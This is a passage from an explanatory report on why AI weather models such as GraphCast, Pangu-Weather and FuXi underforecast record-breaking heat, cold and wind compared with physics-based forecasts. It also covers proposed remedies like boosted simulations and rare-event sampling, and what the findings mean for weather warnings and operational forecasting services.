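When c = 0, the forecast cannot exceed the old record, and when c = 1, there is no cap. If c is 0.25 and the old record is 40 °C, the model forecasts 41 °C for a day that reaches 44 °C, which is three degrees too low.

The AI models' forecasts of records were mostly too weak. If the models simply behaved arbitrarily outside their training range, they should have overshot about as often as they fell short, so a cap on their forecasts needs a further cause. For example, a network might learn that heat stops building near 40 °C because it always did in the training data. FourCastNet's cyclones stopped strengthening in much this way after researchers removed the strongest storms from its training data, but that doesn't show that the same thing happened in the AI forecasts of the 2020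 heatwaves.

### New in one respect, familiar in others

Zhang and colleagues describe the training range in two ways: as a box bounded by each variable's extremes, and as the convex hull of the training data. For temperature and wind at one place, both shapes are easy to draw and most ordinary days fall inside both, but a global weather state has far more than two dimensions.

FuXi describes the atmosphere with 70 values at each of about a million grid points, or about 70 million numbers. The convex hull of its 54,020 training samples, which is the set of all their weighted averages, extends in at most 54,019 independent directions. A new state therefore almost certainly lies outside the hull, even when the weather is ordinary.

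Being outside the box can't be enough to spoil a forecast either. The 249,087 record-breaking events of 2020 occurred at 732 test times, an average of 340 grid cells each time, so nearly every global state that year was probably outside the box somewhere, including on days when the AI models forecast most of the world better than HRES did. It matters whether the state is new in a respect that the network relies on. One heatwave may combine a familiar pressure pattern, winds and dry soil with a temperature one degree above the old record, while another may come from a pattern that has never occurred before.

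Zhang and colleagues define extrapolation by the network's input but select events by the weather at the end of the forecast. A two-day forecast of a record starts from the weather two days earlier, when the grid cell may have been well short of its record. The network then has to produce an unfamiliar output from an input that may be familiar. Separately scoring the records whose starting state was already extreme would show whether unfamiliar inputs are the problem.

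### Averages are rarely extreme

Training on squared error pulls forecasts towards the average outcome, so Wessel and colleagues consider it unfair to compare deterministic AI models with HRES's single run. Zhang and colleagues agree that these models' forecasts lean towards the mean and smooth out sharp wind peaks, but the two groups disagree about how much of the shortfall this explains.

Van Velthoven and colleagues prove that even a perfect forecast of the average looks worse as the selected outcomes become more extreme. Suppose a day is equally likely to reach 38, 40, 42 or 44 °C, so the best forecast of the average is 41 °C. Outcomes above 39 °C have a mean of 42 °C, so for them the forecast is one degree too low on average. It is two degrees too low for outcomes above 41 °C and three for the outcome above 43 °C. The bias grows even though the forecast stays the same and nothing limits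 how high the forecast can go.

The proof holds only for a fixed state of knowledge about the coming weather, and only if the same dataset is used to select the events and measure the errors. It gives the direction of the effect but not its size. Even so, it means that finding a larger bias when records are broken by wider margins is not enough to establish a cap.

Averaging also makes a prediction about lead time. The possible outcomes spread out as a forecast reaches further ahead, so their average should pass the old record less often. A cap fixed near the old record gives no obvious reason for such a decline. Van Velthoven and colleagues counted the forecast records over land in 2020, on a 1.5-degree grid and for the same dates at every lead time:

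| | Heat, 2 days | Heat, 10 days | Cold, 2 days | Cold, 10 days | Wind, 2 days | Wind, 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 3,888 | 1,966 | 562 | 1,159 | 1,210 | 681 |
| Pangu-Weather | 4,728 | 4,100 | 561 | 460 | 1,344 | 1,452 |
| FuXi | 4,616 | 1,158 | 694 | 19 | 1,096 | 38 |
| HRES | 5,489 | 4,874 | 1,066 | 914 | 4,438 | 4,681 |
| Actual, ERA5 | 7,754 | 7,754 | 1,084 | 1,084 | 2,676 | 2,676 |
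| Actual, HRES-fc0 | 4,102 | 4,102 | 1,214 | 1,214 | 5,096 | 5,096 |

FuXi fits the prediction best. Its developers tuned a separate network for days 5–10, and by day ten FuXi forecast almost no cold or wind records. Pangu-Weather's record counts changed little, as expected, because each of its networks learned a single step of at most 24 hours, so training never pushed its ten-day forecast towards the average of possible outcomes. GraphCast's heat and wind counts fell, but its cold count doubled. Averaging can't explain that increase, though GraphCast's slight cold bias might.

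### How fast should the bias grow?

A simple model, an illustration that comes from none of these studies, puts rough sizes on averaging and the cap. It uses the same relation as the forecaster's dilemma: an ideal average forecast contains only the predictable part of a day's departure from normal. Suppose the temperature at one place and time of year follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance V, and R is the predictable share of the variance. On days when the temperature turns out to be y,

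average bias = −(1 − R)(y − μ)

The bias grows linearly with the exceedance even when forecasts have no cap. If R is 0.9, five more degrees of exceedance add half a degree of bias, compared with five degrees under a hard cap.

An R of 0.9 is plausible for forecasts two days ahead. On the 1.5-degree grid, GraphCast's RMSE across all temperatures was 0.98 K against ERA5, so the unpredictable variance is about 1 K². If R is 0.9, the total variance is about 10 K², a standard deviation of about 3.2 K. If the old record is 10 K above normal, the ideal average forecast is 1 K too low on a day that just reaches the record and 1.6 K too low on a day 6 K beyond it.

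The charts by Zhang and colleagues suggest that the bias grows much faster, reaching up to about −5 K when heat records are broken by about 6 K. The charts don't give exact slopes, but an added bias of 0.6 K would be hard to see at their scale, while a hard cap would add 6 K. On this simple model, the heat results look more like a soft cap than like averaging.

The cold and wind charts fit a cap at the old record less well. A forecast capped at the old record can't miss by more than the margin by which the event broke it. For events that broke the record by at least 6 K or 6 m/s, the charts' bias scales reach 10 K and −12 m/s. Unless those events broke the record by far more than that minimum on average, the worst forecasts fell short of even the old record.

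The simple model also treats every day as equally hard to forecast, and the result depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose the predictable variance is 9 K² every day, while the unpredictable variance is 0.5 K² on 95% of days and 9 K² on the other 5%. The overall RMSE is still just under 1 K and R is still about 0.9, but the ideal average is now 1.9 K too low on days 10 K above normal and 7.7 K too low on days 16 K above normal. The bias grows almost as fast as under a hard cap because the hard days make up about 96% of the days that end 16 K above normal.

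Mistakes in the truth data can have the same effect. If ERA5 wrongly shows a cell four degrees beyond its record, a correct forecast will seem to miss by several degrees. Van Velthoven and colleagues cite Christensen and colleagues, who used GraphCast to find errors in ERA5's two-metre temperatures. A steep slope is therefore weak evidence for a cap unless a physics-based model has a much flatter one when scored on the same days against the same data.

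### A single run has the same bias

Averaging runs into trouble when it has to explain HRES's advantage. Imagine a perfect physics-based model whose single run is a random draw from the correct range of outcomes. The run contains the predictable part plus a random part of its own. That random part is unrelated to what the atmosphere goes on to do, so on record days it makes the run too warm as often as too cool, compared with the ideal average. Given the outcome, the mean bias of the single run is the same:

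−(1 − R)(y − μ)

This is true with the mixture of easy and hard days as well. The mean squared errors differ:

ideal average: (1 − R)²(y − μ)² + R(1 − R)V

single run: (1 − R)²(y − μ)² + R(1 − R)V + (1 − R)V

With R = 0.9, V = 10 K² and a day 10 K above normal, the RMSE is about 1.4 K for the average and 1.7 K for the single run. If GraphCast were an ideal average and HRES a perfect single run with the same information, GraphCast would therefore have smaller errors on records, but Zhang and colleagues found that its errors were larger than those of HRES.

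Averaging does explain why the models forecast too few records. In the same example, the single run passes the record as often as the temperature does, but the average forecast passes it only about 55% as often. Two days ahead, the three AI models forecast 50% to 61% as many heat records as ERA5 contains.

Wessel and colleagues report that HRES was warmer than the mean of the IFS ensemble in more than 80% of record cases in 2022, and had a much lower RMSE on them. They attribute this to a single run not shrinking towards the mean. But a random draw from the ensemble's range should be warmer than the ensemble mean only about half the time, so HRES must have had some further advantage. In 2022 its grid was finer than the ensemble's, and the records came from HRES-fc0, its own starting states. If HRES represents a valley as warmer than the coarser ensemble does, that valley will tend to show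 up both as a record and as a good HRES forecast.

Comparing the ensemble means is fairer, since each is an average. On record heat, the IFS ensemble mean had an RMSE of 2.8–4.1 K, depending on lead time, while the means of the two AI ensembles had 1.4–2.9 K. The IFS mean missed records by several degrees even though it averages physics-based forecasts. This is evidence against the idea that neural networks in general are worse than physics-based models beyond the old record, but it doesn't rule out that weakness in GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, which are older and were trained differently.

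### HRES's heat forecasts and the choice of truth

Biegert and colleagues found that HRES forecast too many heat records in 2022. This can explain some of its lead on observed heat records, but not its lead on cold or wind records, because it forecast about the right number of those.

The truth data matter more for temperature. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that changing them reverses the ranking, both in ordinary weather and on heat and cold records. Over all temperatures two days ahead, HRES had a higher RMSE than GraphCast against ERA5 (1.60 K versus 0.98 K) but a lower one against HRES-fc0 (0.96 K versus 1.36 K). HRES also predicted fewer of ERA5's heat records than the AI models did (25% versus 34–38%), but more of those in HRES-fc0 (68% versus 40–43%).

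The study's main comparison scores each model against its own reference data, but it chooses all the events from ERA5, which favours HRES. On these events, HRES's RMSE for heat records two days ahead is 0.87 K on the 1.5-degree grid, lower than its error over all weather. Taking HRES's records from HRES-fc0 instead raises its error to 1.16 K. GraphCast's error on ERA5's records is 1.42 K, so the gap shrinks by about half, though this figure is rough because the two sets of events differ. The remaining gap needs an explanation other than averaging, which alone would favour GraphCast.

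HRES does better than the AI models on observed wind records, whichever dataset is used as truth. This is the best evidence in the coarse-grid data that the AI models have a real weakness. But HRES forecast 66% more wind records than ERA5 contains, which helps it on the observed ones. And when Van Velthoven and colleagues took only cases in which HRES and an AI model both forecast a wind record, each AI model had a smaller error than HRES against ERA5.

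The 2022 test by Biegert and colleagues avoids most of these difficulties, and the operational GraphCast still missed 91% of wind records. Averaging would explain the many misses, but not why HRES had lower errors. Difficulty extrapolating beyond the training data could explain both, but so could a network that blurs narrow bands of wind even in storms like those it was trained on.

### How to separate the explanations

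One way to distinguish averaging from a failure to extrapolate is to group existing forecasts by the temperature forecast instead of the temperature observed. If a model issues ideal averages, the days for which it forecasts 40 °C will average 40 °C. If it has a hard cap at 40 °C, many days that reach 42 or 43 °C will also have a forecast of 40 °C, so the average outcome will be above 40 °C. Biegert and colleagues' measure of miscalibration is close to this test. At long lead times the AI models had much less miscalibration than HRES, which supports averaging as the explanation there. At short lead times uncertainty is small, so averaging should matter least, yet the study found HRES's largest advantage there. The part of that advantage that doesn't come from the truth data supports poor extrapolation or some other defect of the networks as the explanation.

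Another test would compare GraphCast with the mean of the IFS ensemble on the same records, checking both against the same data. If GraphCast's bias still grew faster than the ensemble mean's as the margin over the old record increased, averaging could not be the reason.

A cleaner experiment would use simulated weather, where the truth is known exactly. Wessel and colleagues suggest testing AI models on large sets of climate simulations, and also point to experiments that remove extremes from the training data. Researchers could combine the two by training one network on all the simulated weather and a second without its hottest events. They would then rerun the simulator many times from slightly different starts before each of those events. The mean of the reruns is the ideal average forecast. Suppose an event reaches 44 °C, the reruns average 43 °C, the first network forecasts 42.5 °C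 and the second forecasts 40.5 °C. Of the second network's 3.5 °C shortfall, 1 °C would come from averaging, 0.5 °C from imperfect learning and 2 °C from the missing examples.

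## Training AI models on simulated extremes and physical laws

If AI models forecast records less well because their training data lacks examples, developers could add examples from simulations. Zhang and colleagues suggest doing this, building physical laws into the models, and using methods from extreme value statistics. Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from simulated weather, and very little from forecasts of real events.

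### Making simulated heatwaves stronger

A climate model works much like a physics-based weather model but runs freely for decades. It can produce heatwaves stronger than any observed, though only rarely. In *Storylines for unprecedented heatwaves based on ensemble boosting*, Fischer, Beyerle and colleagues (2023) searched 930 simulated years for heat like that of June 2021 in the Pacific Northwest. Five heatwaves came close, but none matched the real one after the team adjusted for the season and for the model's slightly exaggerated year-to-year variability.

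The team then used ensemble boosting. Starting between five days and three weeks before each simulated heatwave's peak, they changed the atmosphere by amounts as small as a rounding error and ran at least 100 copies of the simulation from each starting time. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, the copies drift apart, and a few develop stronger heat. Copies started less than a week before the peak stayed too similar to the original, while most of those started more than two weeks ahead lost the extreme heat. The strongest copies were 1.1–4.5 °C hotter than the originals. After boosting, four of the five heatwaves exceeded the real one on the adjusted measure.

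Boosting also produced five-day heatwaves 2–3 °C above the record around Paris and 6–7 °C above it around Chicago. Fischer and colleagues urge great caution with these figures because they come from one climate model. In its basic form, the method also doesn't show how likely the boosted events are, and a network trained on too many of them may learn to forecast records too often.

Fischer and colleagues did not train an AI model on their boosted heatwaves. Zhang and colleagues cite FourCastNet as evidence that adding extremes helps, because it forecast strong cyclones better when its training data included some. But those cyclones came from ERA5, so the experiment doesn't show that simulated ones would work as well. Aurora was trained partly on climate simulations and still missed most heat and wind records in the 2022 test. Nobody has compared it with an Aurora trained without the simulations,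 so this result doesn't show whether they helped.

Simulated training data may not need to be realistic. *AI and climate modeling update* (Gavin, 2026), a November 2026 post on the RealClimate blog, describes workshop results suggesting that nearly random ocean temperatures could teach a network more about cause and effect than real ones. Real ocean temperatures change slowly, so a network can do well by predicting that the air will stay much as it is, but it then responds wrongly if the ocean suddenly warms. The results are unpublished, and they concern the response to a warmer ocean rather than forecasts of individual extremes.

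### The claim that five examples are enough

The April 2026 announcement in Smart Cities Dive also reported that as few as five modelled extremes can substantially improve how well an AI model predicts gray swans. The announcement does not describe the experiment, and the *SIAM News* article by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues does not include the result.

The closest match is a conference abstract by Pedram Hassanzadeh, *Teaching AI weather models to forecast gray swan extreme events*. He reports that a few very rare events from a physics-based model can be enough to retrain AI emulators, networks trained to imitate a simulator. The retraining uses transfer learning, which continues from an already trained network. The abstract doesn't give the number of events, the type of weather or the test used.

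The number five is hard to interpret without those details. Five storms lasting ten days each would supply 200 six-hour training steps, so "five cases" may be more data than it sounds. It also matters how much stronger the test events were than the five examples, and whether the retrained network raised more false alarms. The abstract refers to emulators, which suggests that the test was run on simulated weather.

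The Dubai study, published in a journal in October 2026 as *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, shows that further training can change a forecast of a real extreme. But the added training in that study used storms with artificially reduced rain and made the forecast worse.

### Choosing which simulations to continue

Even if a few examples are enough, a physics-based model may need thousands of simulated years to produce them. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, reduce that cost by using an AI model to choose which simulations to continue. They tested the method on PlaSim, a simplified climate model that is fast enough to check the results against 50,000 ordinary runs. After training an emulator on 100 years of PlaSim weather, they searched for extremely hot weeks over France and the US Midwest:

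1. They start 400 PlaSim runs on 2 July from slightly different conditions.
2. They pause the runs every five days. From each run's current state, the emulator makes 100 forecasts of the temperature in the week beginning 1 August. The average of these forecasts is the run's score.
3. They copy runs with high scores and stop runs with low ones, keeping the total at 400. A tiny change to each copy makes it develop differently.
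4. They continue the PlaSim runs and repeat the selection until August.

The early rounds skip the selection so that the runs have time to diverge. When it begins, the average number of copies of a run with score θ is

copies = e^(Cθ) / (average of e^(Cθ) over all runs)

where a larger C makes the selection stricter.

Copying makes hot weeks artificially common, so the researchers weight each run to correct for it. Suppose 40 of the 400 runs look promising, and the selection turns them into 220 copies, an average of 5.5 per original. If 22 of those copies end in an extreme heatwave and no other run does, they count as 22/5.5 = 4 heatwaves in 400 runs, a probability of 1%. The researchers get 22 examples to study instead of about four, without changing the estimated probability.

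The emulator only ranks the runs, while PlaSim produces all the weather. A poor ranking therefore wastes computing time and makes the estimate noisier, but it doesn't bias the probabilities.

The table compares the methods by return period. An event with a return period of 1,000 years has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any one year.

| Method | Runs | Estimated return periods |
|---|---|---|
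| PlaSim guided by the emulator | 400 | Accurate up to 50,000 years |
| PlaSim without selection | 400 | Accurate up to about 50 years |
| PlaSim, selected by current temperature | 400 | Heat levels off beyond about 100 years |
| Emulator alone | 50,000 | Wrong even for events expected every decade or so |

The guided runs produced examples of heatwaves with a return period of 10,000 years more than 100 times as efficiently as ordinary runs. For France, the gain in the precision of the probabilities was smaller, peaking at a factor of 25 and falling to 10 for the rarest events. Lancelin and colleagues think the fall is probably a sampling error. The emulator also needed 100 years of training data, more than the roughly 40 simulated years in the 400 runs of 37 days, although one emulator can be used for many searches.

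PlaSim's climate did not warm during the test, and the study doesn't address how well its rare heatwaves match real ones. The method estimates how often a heatwave will occur, not whether one will arrive next week, but it could improve forecasts indirectly by supplying training examples. UChicago News describes a cycle called active learning, in which an AI model guides a physics-based model towards extremes that then improve the AI model's training. When the heatwave study appeared in *Physical Review Letters* in August 2026, Wikner still described such training as a possible future use, according to the University of Chicago.

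*Can AI Climate Emulators Quantify the Statistics of the Rarest Unseen Weather* (Wikner, Lancelin and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, tested whether emulators can produce unseen extremes without help. The group trained two emulators on 100 years of PlaSim weather and used them to generate 92,000 years. Both produced extremes well beyond their training data, which is evidence that not all neural networks have a hard cap on the extremes they can produce. But the emulators often got the frequency of extremes wrong, partly because they didn't include soil moisture, and one consistently made extremes too weak. A simple correction of the mean and standard deviation removed much of the error.

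### Turning Hurricane Fiona into a storm like Sandy

Researchers can also search directly for a starting state that leads to an extreme. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) did this with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north to Canada in September 2022. They looked for small changes to that state that would instead send Fiona west into the US coast, like Hurricane Sandy in 2012.

They used NeuralGCM, a model that combines physical equations with a neural network. Its software can calculate how a small change to each starting value would affect the forecast. Starting from ERA5, Hakim and Agrawal repeatedly adjusted the starting state to reduce

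loss = (distance from target)² + penalty for large changes + penalty for abrupt first-hour changes

The target was very low pressure near Sandy's landfall point two days later. After 1,000 rounds, the altered Fiona turned sharply west and its pressure fell to 919 hPa, compared with 940 hPa for Sandy. The unaltered forecast had a 976 hPa storm near Nova Scotia. Changes to the surrounding weather mattered more than changes to the hurricane itself, because they allowed Fiona to merge with a high-altitude trough of low pressure.

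The storm's strength depends on an arbitrary choice of how heavily to penalize large changes. The pressure fell only to about 940 hPa when the penalty was five times as strong, and to 896 hPa with no penalty. The method also doesn't estimate how likely such a storm is. None of 1,000 forecasts from randomly altered starting states came close to this result, and the trough was about as cold as any that weather balloons had measured over Virginia at that time of year.

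A search like this may also find a storm that only one model would produce, because of that model's errors. Hakim and Agrawal reran the altered state in two finer versions of NeuralGCM, each with its own learned part, and the finest still gave 929 hPa. This makes it less likely that the result came from one network's errors, but all the versions share the same physical equations. The main search used a grid of 2.8 degrees, roughly 300 km, which can't represent a hurricane's core. The unaltered forecast was far too weak compared with the real Fiona, which stayed at about 930–935 hPa.

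Hakim and Agrawal suggest using such storms as training data, but they did not test whether that improves forecasts.

### Physical equations and physical penalties

Hybrid models such as NeuralGCM keep part of a physics-based model. One step has the form

new state = old state + change from the equations + learned correction

The equations calculate how air, heat and moisture move around the globe. The learned correction covers processes that the equations leave out or that are too small for the grid, such as cloud formation. When Google introduced NeuralGCM in July 2024, its developers reported that its forecasts one to ten days ahead were more accurate than those of purely neural models, according to Axios' *New Google AI weather and climate model improves accuracy* (2024).

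Record heat depends partly on processes that a hybrid model's learned part has to represent, such as solar heating and soil drying. A hybrid could therefore still fail outside its training range, though probably less badly than a purely neural model. This is still a prediction, because none of the tests on record-breaking weather described so far included a hybrid.

Progress has also been slow on hybrids, which are physics-based climate models with learned parts. Gavin writes that they are still mostly experimental because older Fortran code is hard to connect to neural networks written in Python, and the learned parts sometimes become unstable.

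A purely neural model can instead receive a penalty during training whenever its forecast breaks a physical law:

loss = forecast error + λ × violation of the law

For a cyclone, the violation could be the difference between the wind speed and the speed that gradient-wind balance gives for the pressure slope. The number λ sets the weight of the physical law relative to accuracy.

Such a penalty would not necessarily make the predicted extremes more intense, because a weak cyclone can satisfy the balance as well as a violent one. Cyclone tests by Sun and colleagues and by Chalumeau and colleagues both suggest that physical consistency and correct strength are partly separate problems. In *SIAM News*, Sun and colleagues leave open whether physical constraints would improve extrapolation.

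### Extreme value statistics and weighted training

Extreme value theory describes the far end of a distribution by fitting a curve to its highest values. Above a high threshold u, the chance of exceeding it by at least y is approximately

P(X > u + y, given X > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is negative, as is usual for heat, the curve ends at a highest possible value. Take a threshold of 38 °C and a σ of 2 °C. With ξ = −0.25, one in 16 days above 38 °C also exceeds 42 °C, and the upper limit is 46 °C. With ξ = −0.5, the upper limit is 42 °C, so the same event becomes impossible.

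The 2021 heatwave exposed this weakness. Fischer and colleagues fitted such a curve to the hottest five-day periods of 1950–2020 in the Pacific Northwest and got an upper limit of 33.6 °C for the regional average, which the heatwave exceeded. Even when they allowed for warming, they estimated the heatwave's probability at zero or nearly zero. In the PlaSim test, the true return periods fell within the range estimated with extreme value theory, but for the rarest events that range was up to four times as wide as the one from the guided simulations.

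In *Rare event simulations, emulators, machine learning, and Bayesian GEV estimation* (2026), Bouchet, Abbot and colleagues combine observations with climate-model output to improve such estimates, which are still long-term probabilities rather than forecasts for a particular day. Zhang and colleagues point to methods closer to forecasting, including engression, which adds random noise to a network's inputs during training so that the network learns something about values just beyond the data. They did not test any of these methods on weather forecasts.

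Developers could also give extremes more weight in training. Multiplying the squared error on record days recreates the forecaster's dilemma. In the earlier example with nine days of 38 °C and one of 42 °C, counting the hot day nine times raises the best constant forecast from 38.4 °C to 40 °C, which is two degrees too high on nine days out of ten. A threshold-weighted CRPS avoids this because accurate probabilities still score best, even though the probabilities of extreme temperatures get extra weight.

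Giving extremes extra weight in training could help when they are rare in the training data, but it can't make up for having no examples. It may not be essential either, since WeatherNext 2 was trained on the ordinary CRPS and still beat the IFS ensemble on real heat records in tests by Wessel and colleagues.

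## What the findings mean for weather warnings

Hardly anyone has tested these remedies on real forecasts. Zhang and colleagues write that AI models need more testing and development before anyone relies on them alone for early warnings or disaster management. Until then, they consider it vital to fund both physics-based and AI models and run them in parallel. According to KIT, warnings could otherwise come too late or not at all.

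In Tandon's article for the website Carbon Brief, Fischer calls the study a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly. This isn't advice to stop using AI models, which Fischer expects to keep improving.

Two outside researchers in the same article mostly agreed. Martin Schultz of the University of Cologne found the results "not too surprising" and said they justify keeping physics-based models despite the huge amount of computing they require. Leonardo Olivetti, who had found in his own study that GraphCast outperformed HRES on milder extremes, also took the results as a reason not to rely too heavily on AI. But he pointed out that the three AI models belong to an older generation, and that developers of newer probabilistic models claim their models capture extremes better. His caveat looks justified for heat, since Wessel and colleagues found six months later that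 two such models predicted records better than the IFS ensemble.

Some press coverage went beyond the study's findings. heise online listed rainfall among the records that AI models forecast poorly, but the study didn't cover rainfall. The outlet also opened its story with WeatherNext 2, which the study didn't test. According to Dumé's report in *Physics World*, Zhang said one obstacle to testing the latest models is that large technology companies develop some of them and don't make them public.

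### From a weak forecast to a weak warning

A weather service normally starts from several models, including at least one ensemble, and corrects their output for known local errors. Forecasters compare the result with thresholds for dangerous weather and decide whether to warn. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather, wants people to keep making that decision. According to WMO's *Artificial intelligence*, human experts remain responsible for evaluating AI output, interpreting its uncertainty and considering who is vulnerable locally.

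A forecast that is too low does harm when a warning threshold lies between it and the actual temperature. For example, a service might issue a heat warning at 35 °C and its highest warning at 40 °C, which is also the local record. If an AI model forecasts 39 °C for a day that reaches 42 °C, the service issues only the lower warning, and hospitals may prepare for an ordinary hot day. On a day that reaches 39 °C, the same three-degree error would not change the warning, because 36 °C and 39 °C are both between the two thresholds.

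Statistical correction might raise the 39 °C forecast to the 40 °C threshold. But if the model's bias grows as temperatures pass the record, a correction learned from milder days may be too small.

If a physics-based model forecasts 42 °C and an AI model forecasts 39 °C, the forecaster has a reason to look more closely. A forecaster using only AI models might not see such a disagreement, because they tend to miss the same records. This is probably the best practical argument for running both kinds of model, and it holds whichever kind is better on average.

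HRES's advantage on records was largest in the first few days of the forecast, when weather services make many of their final warning decisions. By then, they also have more information, including fresh observations and detailed regional models. On 3 November 2026, for example, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) introduced a physics-based regional model that updates hourly on a 3 km grid. NOAA uses the model's ensemble to estimate the chance of local events such as flash floods. Zhang and colleagues scored model output, not warnings, so nobody knows how many of the weak forecasts would still have affected warnings despite this other information.

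### When false alarms are worth the cost

How often to warn depends on what a miss costs compared with a false alarm. Suppose protection costs 1 unit, an unprotected event costs 20, and protection prevents the whole loss. If p is the probability of the event, the average cost is

with protection: 1

without protection: 20p

Protection is cheaper when 20p is more than 1, so this user should act whenever the probability exceeds 1/20, or 5%. On 100 days that each have a 10% chance of the event, acting every time costs 100 units, compared with about 200 for never acting, even though about 90 of the 100 warnings would be false alarms.

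Biegert and colleagues' counts for heat records in 2022 show how this affects the ranking of models. The table gives the total cost, for every 100 records that occur, to hypothetical users who protect themselves whenever a model forecasts a record.

| Forecast used | Times protected | Records missed | Cost if a miss costs 20 | Cost if a miss costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 152 | 47 | 1,092 | 246 |
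| GraphCast | 60 | 70 | 1,460 | 200 |
| Aurora | 38 | 73 | 1,498 | 184 |
| None | 0 | 100 | 2,000 | 200 |

HRES is the best choice for a user who loses 20 units from each missed record, despite its 99 false alarms. For a user who loses only 2, Aurora is best, and HRES is worse than no forecast. HRES becomes a better choice than GraphCast when the loss from a miss exceeds about 4 units. A user who follows HRES takes protection 92 more times than one who follows GraphCast and is protected for 23 more records, which works out to four units of protection for each extra record.

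This is a rough calculation. It treats every grid cell and time as a separate decision, though a real heat warning covers a whole region for days, and it leaves out that people may stop heeding warnings after too many false alarms. The users in the table also follow the raw forecasts. A GraphCast user with a lot to lose could instead act when the forecast reaches two degrees below the record, which would catch more records but raise more false alarms.

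Choosing that lower trigger requires knowing how uncertain the forecast is, which a single value doesn't show. Suppose the forecast is 39 °C, damage begins at 40 °C, and the errors follow a normal distribution around zero. If their standard deviation is 0.5 °C, the chance of passing 40 °C is about 2%, and neither user should act. If it is 2 °C, the chance is about 31%. The user who loses 20 units should then act, but the user who loses 2 should not, because that user needs a probability above 50%.

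An ensemble gives both users a probability to compare with their own limit. If three of 50 members exceed 40 °C, the probability is 6%, which is high enough for the first user to act. But the probabilities have to be reliable. In 2022, 148 heat records occurred for every 100 expected from the raw IFS ensemble's probabilities three days ahead. If that ratio also held for small probabilities, an event forecast at 4% would have about a 6% chance of happening, and the first user would wrongly do nothing. WeatherNext 2's probabilities for heat records were close to right on average, so it could well have served this user better than the raw, physics-based IFS ensemble.

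### AI models in use in late 2026

ECMWF runs both AI and physics-based models every day. The single-forecast version of its AI model, AIFS, went into operation in February 2025. On 1 July 2025, ECMWF added an ensemble of 51 AI forecasts to run alongside the physics-based system (ECMWF, 2025). It upgraded both AI versions and the physics-based model on 12 May 2026. The European Union's flood forecasting service now shows AIFS forecasts alongside the physics-based ensemble. On 4 December 2026, *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026) announced experimental AI forecasts up to six weeks ahead.

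ECMWF's user guide rates the AI ensemble above the physics-based one on most medium-range scores, but the centre plans to keep both. The reasons it gives in slides from May (ECMWF, 2026) are that physics-based data assimilation supplies the starting states for all its forecasts, that only the physics-based system can deliver the full range of products at the required resolution, and that AI systems that work without it are "not yet operationally proven". ECMWF's spring newsletter also describes the aim as combining the two, not replacing physics-based modelling.

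NOAA, the parent agency of the US National Weather Service, put three new global systems into operation in December 2025. They are a single AI forecast, a 31-member AI ensemble, and a hybrid that combines the AI ensemble with NOAA's 31-member physics-based ensemble. The AI ensemble needs only 9% of the computing power of the physics-based one. In initial tests, the hybrid consistently outperformed both the AI and physics-based ensembles, according to Carrier Management (2026). Part of the gain may come from having twice as many members, but the result is also consistent with the two kinds of model making partly different mistakes.

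The findings on GraphCast are directly relevant to the American system because NOAA built its AI ensemble from that model. It fine-tuned GraphCast on its own recent analyses and saved the network at several stages of training to get 31 versions. These versions could inherit GraphCast's tendency towards mild forecasts. In its announcement, reprinted in WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*, NOAA identifies the ensemble's range of outcomes as the part that developers still have to improve. A range that is too narrow matters most to users who should act even when the chance of an event is only 5%.

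The US National Hurricane Center has probably gone furthest in using AI for official warnings. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the center began using Google DeepMind's model in its official forecasts in 2025. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues also list AICON and GEML, real-time AI models from the German and Canadian weather services, respectively.

Neither ECMWF nor NOAA has announced plans to replace its main physics-based system with AI. ECMWF says that ending HRES as a separate forecast only removed a duplicate. NOAA's new regional model, which replaced several older regional systems, is physics-based.

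The study supports the way these services already worked, and there is no sign that it changed what they do. ECMWF stopped running GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and two other outside AI models less than two weeks after the study appeared, but the reasons it gave were that some of the models had become less accurate after the upgrade, two did not forecast rainfall, and newer models were available.

### Countries without their own physics-based forecasts

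Running a global physics-based model takes a supercomputer, which many national weather services can't afford. According to ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, an AIFS forecast takes less than a minute on one graphics processor. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced in *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* that it was making its cyclone model open source. WMO slides suggest that cheap AI forecasts, once validated, could make national centres more independent.

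These countries have much to gain from warnings. WMO's *World Meteorological Congress endorses actions to promote AI for forecasts and warnings* (2025) quotes the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, as saying that 24 hours' notice of a hazard can cut the damage by up to 30%. In the cost example above, even GraphCast's weak forecasts reduce the cost from 2,000 units to 1,460 for users who otherwise have no forecast.

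Forecasters in Malawi are testing Bris, a high-resolution AI model from the Norwegian Meteorological Institute, which they run using ECMWF software that packages everything a local forecast needs. They compare its results with their existing forecasts and judge whether the results are useful for early warnings. WMO reports that the pilot has improved forecasts, but does not say by how much or whether forecasts of extremes have improved.

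WMO's advice is close to that of Zhang and colleagues. Its congress resolved in October 2025 that AI must complement existing forecasting methods, not replace them, and noted that AI systems still have considerable difficulty with local high-impact weather. WMO also calls for rigorous verification of AI products before weather services use them operationally, and wants national weather services to remain the authoritative source of warnings.

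This verification is hardest in the countries with the most to gain. WMO cautions that AI models may do worse where observations are sparse, in rare events and in conditions unlike their training data. A country with few weather stations could face all three at once, and would have little data to check whether the models do worse there. The study by Zhang and colleagues can't provide that evidence, because its main test had few or no records in South America and Southeast Asia.

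A small weather service can follow the advice to use both kinds of model without its own supercomputer, because WMO's worldwide network of forecasting centres shares its products. A forecaster in Malawi can compare a local AI forecast with a physics-based one from abroad. In the cost example, switching from GraphCast to HRES saves a further 368 units, so the low cost of running an AI model is a poor reason to stop using the physics-based forecasts that other centres already provide.

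### What AI forecasts still need from physics-based systems

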